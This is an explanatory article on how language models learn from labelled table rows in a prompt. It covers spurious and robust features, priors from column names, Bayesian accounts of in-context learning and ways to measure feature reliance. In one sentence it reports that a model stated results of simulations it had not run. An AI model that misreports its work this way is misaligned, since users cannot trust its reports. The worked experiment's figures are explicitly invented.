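# Spurious and robust features when language models learn from examples in a prompt, and the effect of domain knowledge

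## Learning from labelled rows in a prompt

In in-context learning, a language model makes predictions from labelled examples in its prompt, without any change to the weights set during training. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, illustrate it with a translation prompt that pairs *maison* with *house* and *chat* with *cat*, then gives *chien* alone. The model continues with *dog*. The same procedure works on tables, where the examples are labelled rows and the model predicts the label for one more row.

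Learning from labelled rows in a prompt appeals to people who have little data, such as a clinic with a dozen labelled patients. But with so few rows, several columns may fit the labels equally well, some only by chance, and some will stop fitting once the patients come from somewhere else. Unlike most statistical methods, a language model can also use domain knowledge, which is what people know about the subject apart from the example rows. The model may have learned it in pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text, or the prompt may include it. It takes experiments to find out how far this knowledge steers a model towards the columns that keep fitting the labels.

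### Two columns that fit equally well

A small invented table makes the problem concrete. The label is whether a patient has diabetes.

| Row | Fasting glucose (mg/dL) | Clinic site | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92 | North | no |
| 2 | 141 | South | yes |
| 3 | 104 | North | no |
| 4 | 158 | South | yes |
| 5 | 88 | North | no |
| 6 | 133 | South | yes |
| 7 | 97 | North | no |
| 8 | 176 | South | yes |
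| Query | 149 | North | ? |

The eight numbered lines are the example rows. The last line is the query row, whose label the model must predict. A feature is a column, or a simple function of columns, that can be used to predict the label. This table has two such features, "glucose of at least 126" (the usual diagnostic cut-off) and "the clinic is South", and each gets all eight labels right. On the query row, the glucose feature predicts diabetes and the clinic feature predicts no diabetes. Rows where the two features predict different labels are called disagreement rows, and a model's answers on many of them show which feature it follows.

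### From row to text, from text to label

A language model takes text as input, so the rows must first be converted to text. The usual method, described in *Language Model Representations for Efficient Few-Shot Tabular Classification* (2026), joins each column name to its value. The query row becomes something like "fasting glucose = 149, clinic site = North. Answer is", and the example rows appear above it in the same form, each with its answer filled in.

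Other layouts also work. In *Do You Even Need More Data?*, Grushina, Kuvshinova and colleagues (2026) tested five on GPT-4o-mini and four open-weight models: a plain list of names and values, a Markdown table, an HTML table, and versions of the list and the Markdown table with neutral codes for the column names. Layout made some difference, but less than describing the task or adding a few more example rows. The earlier *TabLLM* (2022) turned rows into natural sentences for a model that could read only about 400 words at a time. It also fine-tuned the model on the few labelled rows, which changes the weights, so it was not strictly in-context learning.

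Text is an inefficient way to store a table. *ConTextTab* (Spinaci, Polewczyk and colleagues, 2025) points out that TabuLa-8B, a language model tuned on about three million tables, accepts at most 32 example rows. Context windows have grown since then, but according to *Enhancing Tabular Learners with Context-Aware Semantic Embeddings* (2026), a full table may still not fit into a recent long-context model. Text also imposes an order on rows and columns that the table itself does not have, and shuffling them can change a language model's answer.

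There are two ways to get a predicted label from the model. The simpler is to let the model write its answer and extract the label with a fixed rule. This seldom fails with recent models. In *Variable names provide priors*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked five of them for 603,120 numerical predictions, and ten replies lacked a usable number. The other way is to use the probabilities that the model gives to the candidate labels as its next word. For example, if "1" stands for diabetes and the model gives "1" a probability of 0.30 and "0" a probability of 0.10, with the rest spread over irrelevant words, the score for diabetes is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75. If *a* and *b* are the log-probabilities of "1" and "0", the score is 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

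Grushina and colleagues compared the two methods by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). With 64 example rows, the methods differed by about 0.01 or less for three of the four models (Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and GLM-4.7-Flash). Only the smallest, Qwen3-1.7B, did clearly worse without writing, by 0.06. For an experiment on features, the score is more useful than a bare "yes" or "no" because it shows how strongly the model favours an answer. Some providers don't expose the probabilities, so GPT-4o-mini was left out of that comparison.

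### A function without training

We can call this learning, even though nothing in the model changes, because the example rows alter what the model does with the query row. If D is the set of example rows, x is the query row and M is the model with its fixed weights, then the prediction is M(D, x). For a fixed D, this is a function from rows to labels, f_D(x). Different example rows give a different function from the same weights.

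Garg and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, from scratch on purely numerical prompts. The network had 9.5 million parameters, and each prompt contained examples of a different random linear function of 20 inputs. On new functions, its error fell to 0.02 after 20 examples and to 0.0006 after 40, close to that of least squares, the best possible method. Fewer than 20 examples do not determine the function. In those cases, the network's output followed the part of the function that the examples did determine and stayed nearly flat in the remaining directions. This default came from the random functions in its training, whereas a language model's defaults come from text, which makes them harder to predict.

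Logistic regression, a standard classifier, by comparison fits the diabetes table by adjusting one coefficient per column until its predictions match the eight labels. The adjusted coefficients are the function. Clinic site is coded as zeros and ones, so renaming that column "family history of diabetes" would not change any coefficient.

Tabular foundation models learn in context, as language models do, but are built for tables rather than text. The best known is TabPFN. Prior Labs makes the training data for the latest version, *TabPFN-3* (2026), by drawing a random diagram of causes and effects, filling the starting points with random numbers, passing these along the arrows through random formulas, and choosing some of the resulting quantities as columns and one as the label. The model trains on an enormous number of these tables and no real ones. An earlier version trained on about 130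 million, according to *TabClustPFN* (2026). After training, the model's weights stay fixed. A user supplies up to a million labelled rows, and a single pass through the network returns predictions. For classification, each prediction is an average of the example labels, with more weight on rows that the network represents as similar to the query row.

An artificial table has no subject, so its column names could not mean anything. The 2025 versions of TabPFN and its competitor TabICL therefore ignore column names, as Spinaci and colleagues noted. This is a design choice. ConTextTab, the model from Spinaci's group, trains on real tables and uses their column names, and a commercial version of TabPFN-3 reads text inside the cells.

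The difference comes from the prior, the weight a learner gives each possible rule before it sees the example rows. TabPFN's prior reflects what random tables look like. It can favour smooth relations over jagged ones, but it can't favour glucose over clinic site based on what the words mean. Ma and colleagues describe a language model's prior as subject knowledge that the variable names call up. Such a prior should matter most when rows are scarce, and the comparison by Grushina and colleagues on 24 public datasets fits that. With four example rows, Qwen3-14B averaged an AUC of 0.754, against 0.696 for TabPFN-3 Plus. With 64 rows, TabPFN-3 Plus was ahead, with 0.845 against 0.801. Newer language models have since overtaken Qwen3-14B, so TabPFN may well need a different number of rows to pull ahead now.

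### Robust and spurious features

Langseth, Hellton and Hammer (2026), in *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction*, distinguish between the source population, from which the labelled data come, and the target population, on which the model will be used. A feature is robust if its relation to the label also holds in the target population, and spurious if it predicts the label in the example rows but not in the target population. Whether a feature is robust or spurious therefore depends on both populations. The eight patients come from the North and South clinics. If the target population is patients across the whole country, at clinics that treat every kind of illness, glucose is robust and clinic site is spurious. Clinic site might still be useful if the target population were next month's patients at the same two clinics.

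*The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the subject, defines a feature as spurious if its relation to the label is coincidental or if some outside variable produces that relation.

An irrelevant column can match the labels by coincidence. Suppose that clinic site has nothing to do with diabetes and that each clinic happened to send four patients. Of the 70 ways to distribute the sites over the eight rows, two line up perfectly with the labels, one in each direction, so the chance of a perfect match is about 3%. Real tables have more columns than this one, and among 40 irrelevant columns of the same kind, independent of one another, at least one will match perfectly about 69% of the time. Adding rows quickly lowers the risk. With sixteen patients, eight from each clinic and eight with diabetes, the chance for a single column drops to about 1 in 6,400.

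More rows don't help when the relation is real in the source population. For example, if the South clinic runs the region's diabetes service, nearly everyone there would have diabetes, and a thousand more patients from the same two clinics would only confirm the relation between clinic and disease. That relation disappears when the model is used in a place where patients are not sorted by disease.

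*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) shows how the hospital where a chest X-ray was taken can become a spurious feature. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health. Ranking the pooled images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on both hospitals reached 0.931 on new images from the same two places and 0.815 on images from Indiana University. The researchers then built training sets that differed only in how much prevalence varied between the two hospitals. Performance held up in Indiana when prevalence was equal, but a tenfold difference raised the score only on the original hospitals. These are old image models, but any learner could use the same shortcut when one hospital has many more sick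 patients. The data didn't need a column for the hospital, because a network could identify it from the image alone more than 99.9% of the time.

Langseth and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a target population can differ from the source. Under covariate shift, the mix of patients changes but the relationship between the columns and the label stays the same. Under label shift, the share of positive cases changes. Under concept shift, the relationship between the columns and the label changes. Clinic site can become an unreliable predictor under covariate shift alone, because patients with a glucose of 149 have diabetes in both populations but may be distributed differently across clinics. Under concept shift, even glucose can become unreliable. If the new hospital records it in mmol/L instead of mg/dL, the cut-off of 126 becomes 7.0, and applying the old cut-off would classify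 every patient as healthy. The example rows contain nothing from the target population, so they cannot show which shift will occur.

A feature can be robust without being causal. In statistics, a spurious correlation is one without causation, produced by chance or a common cause. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) reviewed 65 papers and found that very few machine-learning researchers use "spurious" that way. Most ask more practical questions, such as whether the correlation holds on new data, whether it is relevant to the task, whether a person would rely on it, or whether it does social harm. In the paper's example, tidal range and the brightness of the night sky move together because both follow the phase of the moon. Blocking out the moonlight would not lower the tide, but brightness will predict tides next year as well as it does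 now. Similarly, a high glucose reading in the diabetes table is robust even though it is a sign of the disease, not its cause. Causal relations can also differ between populations, as when the same exposure is more dangerous to one group than to another.

### Three routes for domain knowledge

Knowledge about diabetes can reach the prediction through the column names, through a description of the task, or through explicit rules.

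The words "fasting glucose" often occur near "diabetes" in text, so the column name alone can lead a model to use what it learned in pretraining. Researchers measure this effect by comparing the ordinary table with an anonymised one, which keeps the values but removes the column names or replaces them with neutral codes. With codes, the query row reads "x1 = 149, x2 = North". The values can still carry meaning, because "North" looks like a place. Similarly, the coded format of Grushina and colleagues hides the heading "education" but leaves the word "Bachelor" in the cell.

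A task description says what the label means and may name the field. In the diabetes prompt of Grushina and colleagues, the description says that the task is to predict from diagnostic measurements whether a patient has the disease, and that 1 means yes. In their bare version, the task is only to sort the rows into classes 0 and 1. Names and description can vary independently, which gives four kinds of prompt, and an experimenter who changes both at once can't tell which one mattered.

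Explicit rules state domain knowledge in the prompt, for instance that glucose above 120 together with a body mass index above 30 means diabetes. They can supply knowledge that the model would not recall from column names. For example, one sentence can tell the model that the South clinic runs the diabetes service, a local fact probably absent from any training text. A wrong rule can hurt predictions as much as a correct one helps. Grushina and colleagues tested rules only on artificial tables that a language model had generated, with labels that followed those rules, so their results do not show how much harm false rules do. Even correct rules were of limited use alone. Without a task description or example rows, they gave AUCs between 0.573 and 0.653 across five models. With a task description, they gave AUCs between 0.732 and 0.862.

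## Why a few examples cannot show which feature will generalise

### Matches by chance

In the diabetes table, an irrelevant clinic column had a 3% chance of matching all eight labels, given that each clinic sent four patients. A simpler model drops that condition and treats every entry of an irrelevant yes/no column as a fair coin flip. Each entry then matches its label with probability 1/2, so the column matches all *n* labels with probability 2^−n. With *m* independent columns of this kind, the chance that at least one matches all *n* labels is 1 − (1 − 2^−n)^m.

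A column can also be exactly reversed, with "no" wherever the label is "yes". It predicts just as well once the learner flips it. Counting reversed matches doubles the probability for each column. For 20 columns the chances of at least one perfect match are:

| Example rows | Same direction only | Either direction |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 72% | 93% |
| 8 | 7.5% | 14.5% |
| 16 | 0.03% | 0.06% |

A learner that knows smoking does not protect against lung disease can ignore a reversed match between smoking and disease. Clinic site has no natural direction, so the learner has to count both direct and reversed matches. Each extra row halves the chance that a given column matches, so adding one row roughly offsets doubling the number of columns. Keeping the chance that any column matches in either direction below 1% requires 12 rows for 20 columns and 13 rows for 40.

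Columns in real data seldom resemble independent flips of a fair coin. If four of eight patients are ill, a trait that 10% of patients have will match all eight labels by chance with probability (0.1 × 0.9)^4, or about 0.007%. If only one is ill, the probability rises to 0.1 × 0.9^7, or 4.8%. Overlapping columns, such as several measures of body weight, are less likely to include a match than the same number of independent ones.

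Numerical columns are riskier than yes/no columns because the learner can choose the cut-off. If a column holds random numbers for four ill and four healthy patients, 2 of the 70 possible orderings of ill and healthy separate the groups perfectly. That is 2.9%, nearly four times the figure for a yes/no column, and with 20 such columns the chance of at least one match is 44%. Columns can also be combined. Twenty random yes/no columns form 190 pairs, and whether the two columns in a pair agree is another possible feature. With the single columns, that makes 210 features, of which on average 1.6 will fit eight labels perfectly in one direction or the other.

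### What more rows cannot settle

Adding rows soon removes coincidences but not a relation that holds only in the source population, and Langseth and colleagues explain why. The coefficients with the lowest average error on the source population differ from those with the lowest average error on the target population. Maximum likelihood, the standard way of fitting a regression, chooses the coefficients that make the observed labels most probable. As rows accumulate, it converges on the best coefficients for the source. The sample does not show which part of that solution also holds in the target and which part is an artefact of the source. Statisticians call this a failure of identification, because the data do not determine the answer at any sample size.

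The same eight diabetes patients could serve as examples in two different situations. In the first, the clinic sends its model to hospitals across the country, where glucose predicts diabetes and site does not. In the second, the model stays at the same two clinics but the laboratory switches from mg/dL to mmol/L, so site still predicts diabetes but the glucose cut-off of 126 fails. The example rows are identical in both cases, so a method that uses only those rows must produce the same rule for both, and that rule will be wrong in at least one. The query row comes from the target population, and an odd value in it may reveal that something has changed. But it has no label, so it can't show which feature still predicts diabetes.

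Cross-validation is the usual safeguard against rules that fit by luck. It divides the labelled rows into parts called folds, fits the model on all but one fold, and tests it on the remaining one. Langseth and colleagues point out that the folds are samples from the source population. In the diabetes table, both features score eight out of eight when one patient is left out at a time.

A larger sample can even make the wrong choice more likely. Suppose clinic site gives the right answer for 97% of the source patients and glucose for 90%, because some patients at the South clinic take drugs that keep their readings normal. It is hard to tell from eight rows which feature is more accurate, but with a thousand, cross-validation will almost certainly pick clinic site, which is the better rule at those two clinics and useless elsewhere. Labelled patients from a third clinic that treats every kind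 of illness would help, because they come from outside the original source and the two features would often give different answers for them.

Other standard remedies have the same limit. Under covariate shift, statisticians can sometimes give more weight to source patients who resemble those in the target population. But Langseth and colleagues note that if the relation between columns and label differs between the two populations, reweighting the source sample cannot recover the target relation. Ridge regression, which pulls all coefficients towards zero, makes estimates steadier but does not show which effects will transfer. That information has to come from other sources, such as established theory, knowledge of mechanisms, studies of other populations or the judgement of practitioners. Langseth and colleagues obtained it from language models, which improved predictions on four of five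 datasets.

### Two hypotheses and Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule describes how such outside knowledge combines with the example rows. Take two hypotheses about the diabetes table: G, that the label follows glucose, and C, that it follows clinic site. Then

P(G | rows) / P(C | rows) = P(G) / P(C) × P(rows | G) / P(rows | C)

The left side is the posterior odds, which is how probable one hypothesis is relative to the other given the rows. The right side is the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the observed labels are under each hypothesis.

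Suppose that 10% of labels are wrong at random under either hypothesis. All eight patients fit both features, so the observed labels have a probability of 0.9^8, or 0.43, under each hypothesis. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. A learner that starts with odds of 19 to 1 for glucose still has those odds after seeing all eight patients. The same patients would not correct a learner that started at 19 to 1 for clinic site. A learner that starts with even odds would still have no preference after eight hundred patients of the same kind.

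Only example rows on which the features predict different labels can move the odds. Add a patient from the South clinic with a glucose of 95 and diabetes. That label has a probability of 0.9 if labels follow site and 0.1 if they follow glucose, so the row divides the odds for glucose by nine. For a learner that starts at 19 to 1, the effect on the original query row (glucose 149, North clinic) is:

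| Contradicting rows | Odds for glucose | Probability of G | Predicted probability of diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 to 1 | 95% | 86% |
| 1 | 2.1 to 1 | 68% | 64% |
| 2 | 0.23 to 1 | 19% | 25% |

The last column is the weighted average of the two hypotheses' predictions. With no contradicting row, for example, it is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86. The result also depends on how much noise the learner expects, which is rarely specified in a prompt. At 1% noise, a single contradicting row puts clinic site ahead, with odds for glucose of 0.19 to 1, while at 30% noise it takes four such rows.

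The likelihood ratio only compares how well the rules predict labels in the source population. Two patients on medication, both at the South clinic with normal readings, would be enough to make this learner favour clinic site over glucose. That conclusion is correct for the two clinics but would be harmful if applied to the rest of the country. A stronger prior for glucose would take more contradicting rows to overturn, but unless the prior is certain, enough of them will lead the learner to the rule that is best for the source. Domain knowledge therefore has the most influence when there are few rows or when the competing features agree on nearly all of them.

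### In-context learning as implicit Bayesian inference

Ma and colleagues fitted a Bayesian observer to language models' answers, but the idea that in-context learning resembles Bayes' rule is several years older. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) starts from the fact that documents have a consistent structure. A short biography, for example, tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict the next word well, a network must infer from the earlier words what kind of document they belong to. Xie and colleagues call this hidden property the concept. When a prompt pairs Albert Einstein with "German" and Mahatma Gandhi with "Indian", the same ability lets the network infer the concept and continue "Marie Curie was" with "Polish".

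In their formula, the probability of an output is an average over concepts:

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

This is the averaging in the last column of the table above, but over many hypotheses instead of two. For labelled rows, the concept would be the rule that links columns to labels. As examples accumulate, the weight p(concept | prompt) concentrates on the concept that produced them. This would follow from having learned to predict text, without the network ever running an explicit Bayesian calculation.

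Xie and colleagues proved that, with enough examples, such a predictor reaches the lowest possible error. The proof has demanding assumptions:

- The pretraining documents come from a mixture of hidden Markov models, in which a chain of unseen states produces the words and the concept sets the chances of moving from one state to another.
- The network reproduces the probabilities of those documents exactly.
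- The concept behind the prompt is one of the concepts in pretraining.
- Each example carries enough information about the concept to outweigh the unnatural joins between examples, such as the jump from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi".

*What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) stresses that this is not a theorem about arbitrary prompts in natural language.

The last assumption fails for glucose and clinic site if the two agree on every source patient. Xie and colleagues also prove theorems for concepts that the examples cannot distinguish, and there the extra error stays small because such concepts predict similar outputs. But these theorems assume that the query is drawn in the same way as the examples. They don't cover a row from another population where glucose and clinic site disagree, for which the two concepts predict opposite labels.

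They also trained small networks on artificial documents from five concepts, about 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words) in all. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, as the theory predicts, but not for prompts from concepts outside the five. Rearranging the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40%, whereas order makes no difference in the two-hypothesis calculation, because the ratios are multiplied.

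#### Which prior?

If a network behaves like a Bayesian learner, its prior need not be the list of tasks it saw in training. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained small transformers on linear functions of eight inputs and varied how many functions the training data contained. With up to about 64, the networks behaved like a Bayesian learner that considers only those functions possible, and they did badly on new ones. Above a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 functions, further training brought the predictions closer to ridge regression, which is the Bayesian answer when every linear function is possible. These networks solved new problems because they departed from the prior that their training data implied.

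Raventós and colleagues conclude that Bayesian inference over the pretraining distribution cannot fully explain in-context learning. Their result is still consistent with a Bayesian description that uses a broader prior, but it makes a language model's prior hard to deduce from its training text.

#### Do the updates follow Bayes' rule?

Another objection concerns the updating itself. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested for the martingale property, which any Bayesian learner must have when the order of the data carries no information. Suppose a model has seen 50 patients and invents 25 more before it predicts the next one. The invented patients contain no new information, so averaged over many repetitions they should not change the prediction.

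On simple yes/no sequences with 50 observations, most models passed when they generated 25 further values, though GPT-4 was the main exception. Failures were more frequent with 100 generated values. On data from a bell curve, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on a text version that described whether each patient had a symptom and whether they had a disease. All of these models are now obsolete. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) adds that tests based on generated samples can fail to distinguish a change in the model's probabilities from an artefact of sampling, and works with the probabilities directly.

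Later work describes these departures from exact Bayesian updating as regular. In *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025) gave models dice rolls and similar data whose true probabilities changed over time. The models' updates looked Bayesian, except that older observations counted for less, and how much less varied by model. If, for illustration, each row lost 10% of its remaining weight with every row after it, a contradicting diabetes patient seven rows back would divide the odds by 2.9 instead of 9. The odds for glucose would then be 6.6 to 1, compared with 2.1 to 1 under exact updating.

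*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) finds that evidence also grows more slowly than the number of examples, in proportion to N^(1−α). If α were 0.5, four examples would carry twice the weight of one. Both departures change how many contradicting rows it takes to overturn a prior, but a row that fits both features equally well still has a ratio of 1 whatever weight it gets, so it cannot favour either feature.

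Training can bring a model closer to Bayes' rule. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which a model recommends one of three flights after learning a customer's preferences from up to four earlier choices. Gemma 2 9B, a model from 2024, agreed with the Bayesian recommendation about a third of the time, which is chance. Agreement was 69% after fine-tuning on the customers' actual choices and 84% after fine-tuning on the Bayesian recommendations, including those that turned out wrong.

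Newer models do much better if they can reason before they answer. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented a laboratory task with eight fictional classes of protein and six possible experiments. The prompt gives the prior and enough information to calculate the probability of each result. Without written reasoning, five open-weight models gave answers far from the correct posterior. By the end, they assigned the true class at least 30 percentage points less probability than a Bayesian program that chose its own experiments.

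With reasoning switched on, three of the five models (two versions of Gemma 4 and one of Qwen 3.6) were nearly exact, and most of their remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes. In a harder version of the task with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported results of simulations it had not run. Once it could run Python code, it matched the reference.

Filbry and colleagues therefore answer the objection for models that reason, at least when the calculation is spelled out. But an ordinary table comes with no prior in the prompt, so the model must supply its own prior odds for glucose against clinic site, and correct arithmetic will not improve those odds. The user has little control over them either. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that in ordinary in-context learning, training fixes the balance between prior and evidence, and there is no setting to adjust it.

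### A prior over bare numbers

A model still has a prior when the column names are removed. Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, gave models lists of numbers with no subject, in the form "X: 12.4, Y: 0.31", and asked for the next Y. The numbers came from Gaussian processes, statistical models that assign probabilities to whole functions. The kernel of a Gaussian process determines how closely the values at two inputs are related, given the distance between them. The kernels in the experiment included the Matérn ½, which produces jagged curves, and the squared exponential, which produces very smooth ones. Another setting, the length scale, determines how far apart two inputs can be before their values become unrelated.

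The main tests used Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and up to 49 examples. The Qwen3 models' errors were close to those of a Gaussian process with the correct kernel, and well below those of a rule that copies the value of the nearest example. Several Llama and Mistral models did much worse.

To infer the models' priors, Akata and colleagues calculated how probable each guess would be under Gaussian processes with different kernels, given the same examples. For functions of one input, the guesses were most probable under the jagged kernel and least probable under the smooth one, but with three or four inputs, the smooth kernel fitted best. People, by contrast, seem to expect smooth functions in all these cases.

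The jagged result needs caution because a jagged kernel allows a wider range of values, so it gives a reasonable probability to almost any guess. Akata and colleagues checked this by replacing the language models with Gaussian processes that used the smooth kernel, and the analysis still favoured the jagged one. After a correction for the wider range, smooth kernels fitted the language models better in some cases. The tendency towards short length scales remained after the correction, which makes it the better-supported finding.

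In tabular data, a Gaussian process with a short length scale uses each example to predict only for similar values. The highest glucose reading among the eight patients is 176, so this model would give its default prediction for a patient with a reading of 300, while a rule with a cut-off at 126 would predict diabetes. The choice between the two models matters most for target populations whose values lie outside the range of the examples.

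Fine-tuning can change this prior. When Akata and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on smooth functions, its guesses became more probable under smooth kernels. Anonymising a table stops a model from using what it associates with the words "fasting glucose", but the model still has expectations about how numbers relate to one another.

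## Measuring which features a model uses on a table

### Why accuracy is not enough

Accuracy on ordinary test rows has the same limit as cross-validation, because the rows come from the source population, where the spurious feature also predicts the label. If glucose and clinic site give the same prediction for 97 of 100 new patients from the two clinics, a model that follows glucose and one that follows clinic site can differ in accuracy by at most three points, too little to tell them apart with only 100 patients.

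A model can score high on a table without using any of its columns. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (Gorla and Puduppully, 2026) re-examined TabuLa-8B on 165 public datasets. The model got 94.9% of the rows right in a table about strokes, but so does a program that always answers with the most common label. On the 64 datasets with two classes, the model's median gain over such a program was 2.5 points, and on 65 of the 165 datasets it had no gain. Subtracting the program's score is a sensible precaution, but the difference still doesn't show whether the model used glucose or clinic site.

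### Disagreement rows

Testing the model on rows where the two features predict different labels can show which one it uses. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) did this for text in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, using GPT-3 models that are now obsolete. In one of their prompts, every review labelled 1 was a positive review of a film and every review labelled 0 was a negative review of a restaurant, so the label could depend on sentiment or on subject. They then asked the models to label positive restaurant reviews and negative film reviews, and counted how often the answers followed each feature.

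The method carries over to tables unchanged. Let h be a feature, written as a function that gives 0 or 1 for every row, let f(x) be the model's answer for row x, and let D be the set of disagreement rows. Then

h-accuracy = (1 / |D|) × Σ 1[f(x) = h(x)]

where |D| is the number of rows, the sum runs over all of them, and 1[…] equals 1 if the answer matches the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The score compares answers with a feature and not with the truth, so the rows need no true labels and an experimenter can invent them.

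The h-accuracies of the two features add up to 1 when every reply gives one of two labels, because the features predict different labels on every row and each answer therefore matches exactly one of them. If 80% of the answers follow glucose, the other 20% follow clinic site. The sum falls below 1 if some replies contain no usable label, or if there are three or more classes and the model picks one that neither feature predicts. In those cases it is better to report both scores and the remainder.

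The disagreement rows also have to be balanced. Suppose 160 of 200 rows combine high glucose with the North clinic and 40 combine normal glucose with the South clinic. A model that always answers "diabetes", without using any column, would get an h-accuracy of 0.8 for glucose. With 100 rows of each kind, it would get 0.5. Si and colleagues balanced their 16 examples and their 1,200 test items this way. They also shuffled the examples and corrected for each model's general preference for one label, because language models tend to repeat the most frequent or most recent label in the prompt.

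A score of 0.5 is still ambiguous, because the model might always give the same label, guess, follow some third column, or follow glucose on half of the rows. Looking at the two kinds of row separately helps distinguish some of these cases. If *p* is the share of "diabetes" answers on high-glucose rows from the North clinic, and *q* is the share on normal-glucose rows from the South clinic, the h-accuracy for glucose is (p + 1 − q) / 2. A model that always answers "diabetes" has *p* = *q* = 1, while a model that guesses has values near 0.5 for both.

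### A worked design

The following experiment on the diabetes table is an illustration with invented results. The prompt contains 16 example rows. Eight patients have diabetes, high glucose and a file at the South clinic, and the other eight have none of the three. The 200 query rows are all disagreement rows, 100 of each kind.

The experimenter changes both columns in the original table to hold only 0 and 1, under the headings "glucose at least 126" and "South clinic". Otherwise, swapping the column names would produce entries such as "fasting glucose = North", which the model could detect as errors. Two columns of 0s and 1s allow only two different disagreement rows, so the table also has columns for height, appointment hour and patient number. The experimenter checks that none of these predicts the label in the examples, alone or in simple combinations. The label's heading stays the same,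 and glucose comes first in half of the prompts and clinic site in the other half.

| Condition | Headings of the glucose and site columns | Answers that follow glucose |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymised | x1, x2 | 52% |
| True names | glucose at least 126, South clinic | 81% |
| Swapped names | South clinic, glucose at least 126 | 24% |
| True names and one sentence | as for true names | 93% |

The last column gives the share of answers that follow the true glucose values, whatever their heading. The effect of domain knowledge is the change in this share. True names raise it by 29 points over the anonymised table. Swapped names lower it by 28 points, so 76% of the answers follow the column mislabelled as glucose. Adding the sentence to the true names raises the share by another 12 points. The sentence might read "The South clinic runs the region's diabetes service, and the new patients come from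 general clinics." An order to use glucose would instead test whether the model obeys instructions.

Standard errors show how much of these differences chance could explain. The standard error of a share *p* among *n* independent answers is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 200 answers and a share of 50%, it is 3.5 points, which gives a 95% interval of about ±7 points. All four conditions use the same query rows, so comparing them row by row gives a more precise estimate of the difference. If true names switch 64 answers to glucose and 6 away from it, the gain of 29 points has a standard error of 3.6 points, compared with 4.5 if the two conditions are treated as separate samples.

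These figures account only for the choice of query rows. All 200 answers depend on the same 16 examples, and another 16 patients might lead the model to a different function. If the share of answers that follow glucose varies between sets of examples with a standard deviation of 12 points, the standard error with a single set is about 12.5 points, and even a million query rows would not bring it below 12. Spreading the 200 answers over ten sets of examples, 20 for each, reduces it to 5.2 points. Si and colleagues used three sets per experiment, which is few if the sets differ this much.

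### Relation score and prior weight

A yes/no answer either follows a feature or doesn't, but a numerical prediction can follow it partly. For numerical predictions, Ma and colleagues measure how the prediction changes when two inputs swap values. One of their 25 tasks is to predict how far a beam bends under a load. For a rectangular beam, the bending is proportional to 1 / (width × depth³), so depth matters much more than width. In every example row, width and depth are equal, so the bending is proportional to 1 / width⁴. Because the two columns are identical, only their names show which one is the depth.

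The query rows come in pairs, such as width 100 and depth 200, then width 200 and depth 100. If ŷ(u, v) is the model's prediction for inputs u and v, and f is the true formula, the relation score is

T = log[ŷ(u, v) / ŷ(v, u)] / log[f(u, v) / f(v, u)]

In the beam example, the first beam bends a quarter as much as the second according to the formula. A model that predicts this ratio gets T = 1. A model that reverses the roles of the two columns predicts a ratio of 4 and gets −1. Equal predictions give 0, and a ratio of one half gives 0.5. Because the score depends only on the ratio, a model whose predictions are all double the correct values still gets T = 1. T therefore measures which roles the model gives the two columns, separately from its accuracy.

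Ma and colleagues gave both inputs the same unit so that the model could not infer their roles from the units. For each set of examples, they took the median score of three pairs. They reversed the column order in half of the sets so that a preference for the first column would average out. They compared three versions of each prompt: one with the correct names, one with the names swapped, and one with neutral descriptions.

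The prior weight builds on this score. It is the share of a prediction due to what the names suggest, from 0 to 1, and it becomes informative once some examples contradict the names. If T_names is the score with the correct names and T_anon the score with neutral descriptions, both with the same examples, then

prior weight = (T_names − T_anon) / (1 − T_anon)

Suppose that five contradicting examples bring the score to −0.8 without names and −0.2 with them. The names still have influence, although a score of −0.2 alone would suggest otherwise. They raise the score by 0.6 out of a possible 1.8 points, the distance from −0.8 to 1, so the prior weight is 0.33. This weight is 0 if names make no difference and 1 if the model ignores the contradicting examples. It becomes unstable when T_anon is close to 1, because names can then barely raise the score.

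The same calculation works for the yes/no design. If a share *a* of answers follows glucose, the score is 2a − 1, and the formula simplifies to (a_names − a_anon) / (1 − a_anon). In the invented results, that is (0.81 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.60. For the beam, *a* corresponds to the weight π of the correct relation in the prediction. If a model mixes the correct and reversed relations on a logarithmic scale, then T = 2π − 1.

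### Permutation and SHAP

Disagreement rows compare two features that the experimenter chose in advance. Attribution methods score every column, so they can reveal that the model uses a third column nobody suspected.

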